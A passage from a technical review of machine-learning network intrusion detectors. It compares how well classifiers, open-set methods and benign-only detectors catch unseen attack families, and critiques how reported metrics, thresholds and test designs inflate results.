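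Choosing a detector by AUROC can also lead to the wrong choice. Averaged over the hidden families, XGBoost had a slightly higher AUROC than the random forest (0.966 versus 0.963), but it caught only about half as much at the chosen threshold.

The problem extends beyond flow records. *A baseline for unsupervised advanced persistent threat detection in system-level provenance* (2019) covers detectors that look for attacks in records of what programs do on a computer. It reports AUROC values mostly between 0.75 and 0.99, but the same methods ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 on a measure that gives more weight to attacks near the very top of the ranked list.

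*VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) reports a useful measure alongside AUROC for held-out families, the false-positive rate an operator would have to accept to catch 95% of attacks. A small neural network trained on UNSW-NB15 without the exploit family had an AUROC of 0.955 on that family, but catching 95% of the exploit flows would have meant flagging 41.8% of benign traffic.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that there is still no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-positive rate. The answer depends on how many decisions the detector makes. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of industrial plants, a detector decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, so a 1% rate produces about 29 false alarms a day. On the network with 10 million flows, the same rate produces 100,000. Zaro's 1% is therefore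 lenient, and a stricter threshold could only lower the detection rates.

### A weighted F1 above 0.97 with nothing detected

Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, calculated new features from flow records, mostly measures of how much packet sizes and timings vary. They trained a random forest and LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, on CIC-IDS2017 without its botnet and infiltration families, using conventional features, the new features, or both. The test set had 157 botnet flows, two infiltration flows and 182,177 benign flows.

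None of the six detectors caught any attack flows, yet their weighted F1 scores ranged from 0.974 to 0.998. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the benign and attack classes, weighted by class size, and benign flows make up 99.9% of this test. A detector that never raised an alert would score about 0.9987, slightly more than the best of the six.

The result is most useful as a warning about that metric. It is weak evidence about infiltration, which had only two flows, and its figure for botnets conflicts with Zaro's, whose random forest caught 94.0% of unseen botnet flows. The thresholds explain part of the difference. Bouke and colleagues used the default threshold of 0.5, at which the forest with conventional features flagged only 0.13% of benign flows. But that forest also had an AUROC of 0.43, meaning botnet flows tended to score lower than benign ones, so a moderately lower threshold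 probably wouldn't have helped much. The data may matter more, because Bouke and colleagues appear to have used uncorrected labels, under which many "botnet" flows are failed connections, whereas Zaro counted those as benign.

### Better results on UNSW-NB15

In 2021, Sarhan and colleagues got much higher detection rates for hidden classes. They tested a random forest and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network, on UNSW-NB15, removing each of its nine attack classes from training in turn. On average across the classes, the MLP caught 85.5% of the hidden attacks and the forest caught 80.7%. They concluded that learned detectors can protect organisations against most zero-day attacks "to a significant extent".

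Their main exception was Fuzzers, attacks that send a program random or malformed input in search of flaws. The MLP caught 20.1% of these and the forest 14.8%. Sarhan and colleagues did not hold the false-positive rate fixed, which makes detection of Fuzzers look somewhat worse than it is. When they hid Fuzzers, the forest flagged only 0.06% of benign flows, compared with 0.33% to 0.38% when they hid any other class. A lower threshold would have caught more Fuzzers without exceeding the usual false-positive rate.

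They also ran the test on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, which another flow exporter produced from the same packet recordings.

| Hidden class | MLP, original features | MLP, NetFlow features | Random forest, original features | Random forest, NetFlow features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzers | 20.1% | 76.2% | 14.8% | 51.3% |
| Exploits | 90.3% | 81.5% | 94.4% | 59.3% |

With NetFlow features, Fuzzers became much easier to catch and Exploits became harder, although the attackers' packets were the same. Sarhan and colleagues recommend NetFlow features because the averages rose by about seven points. The opposite changes in the two classes suggest a more cautious conclusion, that whether an attack is familiar depends on the features used to describe it.

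The high overall rates may be partly due to the testbed. Each packet carries a time-to-live value (TTL), which the sending machine sets and each router lowers by one. Bouke and colleagues found that the sender's TTL alone separates attacks from benign traffic in UNSW-NB15 with an AUROC of 0.989. If the machines that launched the attacks had a distinctive TTL, a detector could learn it from eight attack classes and use it to recognize the ninth. Sarhan and colleagues dropped addresses, ports and timestamps but don't list the TTL among the fields they removed. Holding out an attack family doesn't remove such a shortcut, because the training and test traffic still come from the same network. Repeating Sarhan and colleagues' experiment without the TTL would show how much it contributed.

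### Why some unseen families are easy

Sarhan and colleagues attribute the differences in detection between classes to how much each hidden class differs from the rest. They measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the values in one dataset would have to move to match those in another. On the original UNSW-NB15 features, the average distance was about 0.2 for most hidden classes, 0.5 for Fuzzers and Exploits, and 1.0 for the Generic class.

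This fits Fuzzers but not the others. The MLP caught 95.9% of Generic flows despite the largest distance, and both models caught at least 90% of exploits. The distance compares the whole training set with the whole test set, so it grows with the size of the hidden class. If a class makes up 10% of the test data and its values lie 1 unit from everything else, the distance is about 0.1, but if it makes up 1%, the distance is about 0.01. Generic accounts for most of the attack flows in UNSW-NB15, which raises its distance. The distance also has no direction, so it doesn't show which side of the model's decision boundary a hidden class falls on. A class can be far from all known attacks and still be detected because it lies on the attack side.

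Unseen DDoS in CIC-IDS2017 is the clearest case of training on one attack family helping detectors catch another. Zaro suggests that all four detectors caught it because DoS floods remained in training and both kinds of attack involve large volumes of traffic. Ghosh, Jameel and El Gamal (2023), in *A Study on Transferability of Deep Learning Models for Network Intrusion Detection*, had studied such transfer directly by training a neural network on benign traffic and a single attack, then testing it on each of the others. With the original training data, they found transfer only among the DoS tools and DDoS.

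| Attack in training | Other attacks the model detected |
| --- | --- |
| DDoS | Hulk |
| Hulk | DDoS |
| GoldenEye | DDoS, Hulk, Slowhttptest, Slowloris |
| Slowhttptest | GoldenEye, Slowloris |
| Slowloris | GoldenEye, Hulk, Slowhttptest |

Hulk and the DDoS tool both flood a server with requests, which could explain why training on either one helps a model detect the other. GoldenEye also floods the server, but it holds connections open as the slow tools do, so a model trained on it may learn both patterns. Ghosh and colleagues try to explain the one-way relationships by counting the features that an automatic selection method keeps for each pair of attacks, but this count can't explain them because it is the same in both directions.

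Detectors can miss an unseen attack even when it behaves like one they were trained on. Zaro's neural detectors missed 96% of unseen DoS flows despite being trained on DDoS, while the tree ensembles caught nearly all of them. Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that a neural network trained on DDoS should have recognized Hulk, the source of most DoS flows in the dataset. The results may conflict because Ghosh and colleagues' model had the destination port as an input, which Zaro removed, or because their data were uncorrected.

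A strict threshold can also cancel the benefit of training on a related attack. In another experiment, Bouke and colleagues trained LightGBM on Monday to Thursday of CIC-IDS2017, including the DoS attacks, and tested it on Friday's traffic. It missed most of the DDoS flows. One of their breakdowns gives a detection rate of 18.2%, and another gives at most 0.5% during the periods when DDoS dominated. Both are far below Zaro's 100%. The AUROC over the whole day was 0.86, and the detector flagged only about 0.02% of benign flows. The DoS examples may well have raised the scores of DDoS flows, but not enough to pass such a strict threshold.

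Santillana removed both families at once. The neural network's AUROC on them was 0.852, and catching 95% of their flows would have meant flagging 34% of benign traffic. This shows that floods are not always easy to recognize, but it doesn't measure how much DoS examples help with DDoS, because both the model and the release of the data were different.

The dataset contains no attack comparable to a port scan. A scan typically consists of many brief exchanges that look unremarkable individually. Bouke and colleagues compared how much packet sizes vary in the two directions of a flow. The difference was at or near its maximum, as happens when one side's packets are all the same size, in 99.6% of port-scan flows, 57.8% of benign flows and only 4.5% of Hulk flows. Based on this feature, a detector trained mainly on Hulk attacks could classify a port scan as benign.

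Santillana's neural network did worse than chance on unseen port scans, with an AUROC of 0.426, while XGBoost reached 0.830. When Santillana added labelled port scans to the training data, the neural network's AUROC rose to 0.991. The flow records therefore contained enough information to tell most scans from benign traffic, but the network had not learned to use it without examples. This result and XGBoost's score cast doubt on Santillana's explanation for the failure, which is that in flow records a scan looks "exactly like" a benign program contacting a port.

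## Do detectors designed for unknown attacks solve the problem?

Most of the detectors in the held-out family tests were ordinary classifiers, not designed to recognize unfamiliar attacks. Researchers have tried two alternatives to closed-set classification. Open-set recognition keeps the list of known classes but lets the detector reject a flow that fits none of them. Benign-only detection drops the list of attacks and flags whatever departs from normal traffic. Reported results for more specialised designs are far better than those for Zaro's simple versions of both, but the specialised designs are often tested in ways that make unknown attacks easier to catch than they would be on a working network.

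### Open-space risk

In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its standard formulation. A classifier assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs far from any training example, where it has no good basis for choosing one. They call these regions open space. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier assigns a particular class and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space, and S a region large enough to contain both O and the training examples. The open-space risk of the class is

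R(f) = ∫ f(x) dx over O / ∫ f(x) dx over S

Open space risk is the fraction of the region assigned to a class that lies in open space. Scheirer and colleagues train a classifier to keep both this risk and training error low.

Suppose a detector uses only the duration of a connection. In training, attacks last up to 10 seconds and benign connections last 20 to 30 seconds, so the detector classifies everything longer than 15 seconds as benign. If the longest possible connection is an hour, the benign range is 3,585 seconds wide. Only 20 of those seconds are within 5 seconds of the benign training range, so the open-space risk, the share of the benign range outside that margin, is 99.4%. An intruder who spends 50 minutes copying files would pass as benign. Adding an upper limit of 40 seconds to the benign range cuts the risk to 20% and catches the intruder.

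The limit also flags a harmless 50-second download but not a 25-second attack. Open-space risk covers only attacks unlike anything in the training data, so a detector can have low open-space risk and still miss every attack that resembles benign traffic.

### Three rules for rejecting a flow

The simplest rule rejects a flow when the classifier's highest softmax probability is below a threshold. Variants use the gap between the two highest probabilities, or the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. Boult et al. write in *Learning and the Unknown* that "uncertain is not unknown". In the duration example, a typical classifier becomes more confident as a connection gets further from the boundary, so it would label the 50-minute theft benign with more confidence than any other connection. A confidence threshold therefore doesn't limit open-space risk.

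Bendale and Boult (2015) developed OpenMax for images in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. It checks whether an input resembles the class that the network scores highest.

1. For each known class, average the network's final scores over the training examples it classified correctly. This gives a typical pattern of scores for the class.
2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances.
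3. For a new input, use the distribution to turn its distance from a class average into a probability that it is an outlier.
4. Reduce the scores of the top few classes according to these probabilities, and give the amount removed to an extra class called "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the scores. Reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is too low.

(The formula printed in the paper reduces scores for inputs near the average instead of far from it, but the text makes the intention clear.)

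The earlier file-theft example had scores of 2.0 for benign, 0.5 for denial of service and 0.1 for scan. Suppose the flow has a 95% probability of being an outlier for the benign class, and OpenMax revises only that score. The benign score drops to 0.1 and "unknown" gets 1.9. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 63%, and the detector rejects the flow. With an outlier probability of 40%, benign would keep 1.2 and "unknown" would get 0.8, so benign would still have the highest score.

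Distance-based methods drop the softmax step and reject a flow that is too far from the known classes. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes a version in which open space is everything farther than a radius r from every training example. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) shows more generally that a threshold can limit open-space risk for scores built from functions that decrease with distance from the training data.

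The guarantee applies only in the space where the detector measures distance. OpenMax uses the network's scores, and two very different flows can produce similar scores. For a NIDS, the danger is an attack that produces the same scores as benign traffic. Bendale and Boult also say that OpenMax will probably accept an unknown class that is a slight variation on a known one, such as another species of shark.

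OpenMax usually improves on a confidence threshold, though by varying amounts. In Bendale and Boult's test on 80,000 images, it correctly handled 3,450 more images than the best softmax threshold did. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), a study of an electronic nose, reports an AUROC of 0.928 for OpenMax and 0.567 for softmax confidence. On network traffic, Wilkie and colleagues got only 0.720 with OpenMax.

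### How benign-only detectors measure strangeness

An autoencoder compresses a flow's features, rebuilds them, and uses the reconstruction error as its anomaly score, for example the sum of (x_j − x̂_j)² over the features, where x̂_j is the rebuilt value of feature x_j. The compressed version has room only for patterns that are common in the training traffic. If benign flows carry about 500 bytes per packet, the autoencoder can store one number for size and rebuild both the packet count and the byte count from it. A flow with 100 packets and only 4,000 bytes doesn't fit that pattern, so the autoencoder rebuilds it inaccurately. However, it may rebuild a large file theft at 500 bytes per packet almost perfectly, which would give the theft a low anomaly score.

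Each split in an isolation forest uses one randomly chosen feature. With 82 features, about 91% of eight-split paths never use a given feature, so the forest can easily miss an attack that is unusual in only that feature.

Autoencoders and isolation forests both assume that attacks look unusual and benign traffic doesn't. Wilkie and colleagues measured how much benign traffic each detector would have to flag to catch 95% of each attack class. Their autoencoder would have to flag 7% for DDoS and 38% for botnet traffic. Their isolation forest would have to flag an average of 59% across 11 attack classes. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs* (2025) concludes that the false-positive rates of such detectors are too high for practical use.

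### Four recent designs

Wilkie and colleagues (January 2026) combine the two approaches. Their neural network learns to place benign flows close together and known attacks far away, and it scores a new flow by its distance from the benign centre. The known attacks help the network learn to distinguish benign traffic, but a new attack can get a high score without resembling them.

*Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (Tran, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses packet contents instead of flow records. A neural network compresses each packet to 12 numbers, boosted trees classify it, and a second model estimates whether that classification is wrong. The detector treats packets with high uncertainty as unknown.

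Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, address overconfidence, in which a classifier labels an unknown input with high confidence. They add random noise to a trained classifier's weights and measure how much its output changes. In their data, the output changes less for unknown classes than for known ones. Two more classifiers then sort the flows that this test leaves undecided.

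*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) describes a detector trained only on benign traffic. The detector learns a set of boxes for each server. Each box sets allowed ranges for some of eight features, such as a mean packet length of 430 to 610 bytes. A flow that fits none of its server's boxes triggers an alert.

| Study | Classes called unknown | Choices of unknown tried | How the threshold was set | Unknown share of the test |
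| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilkie and colleagues | Heartbleed and SQL injection | One in the main test | No threshold; AUROC, and false positives at 95% detection | Not stated |
| Tran and colleagues | Denial of service in one dataset, Slowloris in another | One per dataset | From the ROC curve; also results with 5% of known packets rejected | Half |
| Zhao and colleagues | A random half of the classes in each of three datasets | Five runs, but the paper doesn't say if the classes changed | Best validation accuracy, with unknown classes in the validation data | 69%, 37% and 57% |
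| Fu and colleagues | All attacks | None needed, since training had no attacks | No score threshold; the edges of the boxes decide | Half |

(The shares for Zhao and colleagues are calculated from their reported accuracy, recall and detection rates.)

### How unknown were the unknown attacks?

Wilkie and colleagues' detector caught 95% of the unseen attacks while flagging 0.5% of benign flows, averaged over the two classes. The best of the other methods had to flag 11.9%. But an ordinary neural network, not designed for unknown attacks, had to flag only 0.6% to catch SQL injection. It had trained on two other web attacks from the same testbed, which probably made SQL injection easy to detect.

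Heartbleed was a harder test for classifiers, and the ordinary network failed it completely. But one version of the autoencoder did better than the new detector, flagging 0.08% of benign flows compared with the new detector's 0.7%. The new detector's advantage is that it did well on both attacks. This is promising, but all 20 training runs used the same two attacks. The smallest attack class in the dataset has 11 flows and is probably Heartbleed, in which case 95% detection means catching all 11.

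Tran and colleagues' results depend heavily on which attack was unknown. With 5% of known packets rejected, their recommended method caught 59.0% of Slowloris packets in a dataset from internet-connected devices, but only 14.5% of denial-of-service packets in CIC-IDS2017. A simpler method, using the gap between the two highest probabilities, caught 21.2% of those denial-of-service packets despite its lower AUROC (0.710 against 0.745). The classifier had mislabelled about one in six of the known packets in these tests, an unusually large share, which may have made the task harder than normal.

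Slowloris may not have been entirely unknown either. Tran and colleagues chose a configuration that reuses a compression network trained on CIC-IDS2017, which contains Slowloris. If they used this configuration in the Slowloris test, as the paper suggests, part of the detector had been trained on the same type of attack.

Scheirer and colleagues propose a measure of how open a test is:

openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (test classes + classes to identify)]

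Wilkie and colleagues trained on 12 classes, including benign traffic, and tested on 14, which gives an openness of 3.9%. Tran and colleagues' device test had nine classes in training and ten in the test, for an openness of 2.7%. Making half the classes unknown, as Zhao and colleagues did, gives about 18%. Scheirer and colleagues expect openness to approach 100% in almost any unrestricted real problem. The formula only counts classes, so it doesn't reflect that SQL injection was easier than Heartbleed, but it shows how close these tests are to the closed set.

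It would help to repeat the test with different attack classes treated as unknown. The electronic-nose study held out every class in turn, and *MI²DAS* (2026), on industrial networks, tested several ways of dividing attacks into known and unknown. Even then, the known and unknown attacks would come from the same testbed, so the data would still contain shortcuts specific to it, as in held-out family tests.

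### Tuning on the unknown classes

A developer can't tune a detector on attacks nobody has recorded, but Zhao and colleagues tuned theirs on samples from the same unknown classes they used in the test. They put a fifth of the samples from each unknown class in the validation data and chose the threshold, the amount of noise and other settings that gave the best accuracy there. The settings differ a lot between datasets, with thresholds of 13.0, 4.5 and 9.9.

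Their method also trains on the test traffic. It first flags the flows whose output changes least under noise, then trains a classifier to separate these from the known training data, and applies it to the remaining flows. It never uses the true labels, but it does learn what the unknown attacks look like. This step accounts for much of the result:

| Dataset | Accuracy with noise alone | Accuracy with the full method | Unknown flows caught by the full method |
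| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCADA | 72.0% | 99.96% | 100% |
| GAS | 73.0% | 95.3% | 88.7% |
| ELECTRA | 99.65% | 99.66% | 100% |

The extra classifiers work when a large share of the traffic is unknown, as it was here. On a network where unknown attacks are rare, nearly all the flows flagged in the first step would be ordinary traffic, and the next classifier would learn to call similar traffic unknown. OpenMax, which caught 49% to 80% of the unknown flows in this study, doesn't train on the test traffic, so the comparison favours the new method.

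Tran and colleagues' choice of threshold has a related problem, because it relies on an ROC curve for unknown attacks, and drawing that curve requires labelled examples of them. Bendale and Boult also used examples of unknowns to choose OpenMax's settings, but they describe this as basic calibration and say that tuning for all unknowns is impossible. Wilkie and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on held-back benign traffic, as Zaro did, so that no attack examples are needed.

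Attacks influenced the design of Fu and colleagues' detector, although its training data contains none. They chose box-shaped boundaries after comparing six types of model on labelled traffic from CIC-IDS2017, one of the datasets in their main test. This is much weaker tuning than Zhao and colleagues', and the detector also did well on five other datasets.

### When unknown attacks are one flow in 10,000

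Making half the test data unknown greatly inflates precision. In Tran and colleagues' Slowloris test, for example, the detector rejected 59% of unknown packets and 5% of known ones. The table applies those rates to 20,000 packets.

| | Half unknown | 1 in 10,000 unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown packets in the test | 10,000 | 2 |
| Unknown packets rejected | 5,900 | about 1 |
| Known packets rejected | 500 | about 1,000 |
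| Share of rejected packets that are unknown | 92.2% | 0.12% |

This is the base-rate problem again, and it affects much better detectors too. On CIC-IDS2017, Fu and colleagues' detector caught 99.64% of attack flows and flagged 0.34% of benign ones, which gave an F1 score of 99.65% in their balanced test. At those rates, if one flow in 10,000 were an attack, only about 3% of alerts would be real. *GESR* (2026), another benign-only detector, avoids the problem by ranking suspicious machines and reporting detection at fixed low false-positive rates.

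Fu and colleagues' rates are still very good for a benign-only detector, and far better than those of Zaro's autoencoder. The separate rules for each server may partly explain the difference, since a flow that is normal for a mail server can be odd for a printer. But in a staged dataset, most attacks may target a few machines, and if those machines receive a narrow range of benign traffic, almost any attack on them will stand out. Results for each server would show whether this happened.

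### Normal traffic is many things

Benign-only detectors need a good description of normal traffic, but the "benign" label covers everything that isn't an attack. In *What Does Normal Even Mean?*, Wilkinson and Thomson (2025) looked for natural groups in the benign traffic of three datasets, using two algorithms that don't need the number of groups in advance.

| Dataset | Groups found by HDBSCAN | Groups found by Mean Shift |
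| --- | --- | --- |
| UNSW-NB15 | 4 | 5 |
| NSL-KDD | 3 | 75 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 6 | 35 |

The two algorithms agreed moderately well on which flows belong together, so the groups probably reflect something real, but the number of groups is more arbitrary. Wilkinson and Thomson required each HDBSCAN group to have at least 10,000 flows. Their CIC-IDS2017 sample had only 56,000 benign flows, so the algorithm could find at most five groups plus the leftovers. Smaller minimum sizes produced many more groups.

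Giving each group its own label didn't improve a random forest's accuracy on any of the datasets. This is evidence about supervised classifiers, which can find such groups without separate labels while learning to distinguish benign traffic from known attacks. Such groups are a bigger problem for a detector trained only on benign traffic. Suppose half the flows are 100-byte lookups and the other half are 5 GB backups. The average flow is about 2.5 GB, so a detector that measures distance from the average would classify a 2.5 GB file theft as normal. Fu and colleagues avoid this by using many small boxes, 15,850 for CIC-IDS2017.

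More boxes don't help with benign traffic that nobody has recorded yet. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a detector trained only on benign traffic. Its accuracy was under 50% after two days of training data and over 96% after another day that included new kinds of benign activity. Fu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they trained on Tuesday's benign traffic, tested on later days and updated the rules but not the neural network. Precision fell by 19.5 percentage points. If the detection rate stayed about the same, the detector flagged roughly a quarter of benign flows. Their full system also retrains the network on false alarms, but an operator has to confirm them first.

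### An attacker who knows the rejection rule

*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes two ways to attack a rejection rule. An attacker can make something new look familiar, so the system accepts it, or make something familiar look new. Against a NIDS, the first attack gets an intrusion past the detector, and the second could overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

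An attacker who knows Fu and colleagues' rules can work out what to change. Suppose a password-guessing flow has a mean packet length of 400 bytes and 8 outgoing packets, and the nearest box requires 430 to 610 bytes and 9 to 22 packets. If the other features already fit, the attacker needs to pad the packets and send one more. Fu and colleagues prove that the smallest change that can evade the detector equals the distance to the nearest box, measured by the feature that has to move the most. This lower bound holds however much the attacker knows, but only in feature space.

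An attacker may need to change traffic only slightly to evade Wilkie and colleagues' detector. In a separate analysis with two other attack classes held out, they measured distance from the benign centre on a scale from 0 to 2. Benign flows averaged 0.004, known attacks 1.92 and the unseen attacks 0.04. The paper describes the unseen attacks as lying at right angles to the centre, which would be a distance of 1. If the printed figures are right, the unseen attacks were very close to the benign traffic, and the detector could separate them only because most benign flows were even closer to the centre.

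None of the four studies tests an attacker who adapts to the detector. Wilkie and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues, acknowledge this and leave such tests to future work. Related experiments suggest such attacks are feasible. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes PANDA, a method that turns packet sequences into images, alters them to lower an autoencoder's anomaly score, and can turn them back into packets. The paper's defence checks for signs of such changes and scores at least 0.99 on every reported measure. Those scores are for PANDA-style attacks, and an attacker who knew about the checks could try to pass them too.

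An attacker can also exploit detectors that learn from feedback. Fu and colleagues prove that updates to their system never remove anything from the benign region, so it continues to accept normal behaviour it has already learned. But if an operator wrongly confirms an intruder's flow as a false alarm, the system can learn to accept that traffic too. Later updates won't undo the mistake, so someone would have to find the rule and delete it by hand.
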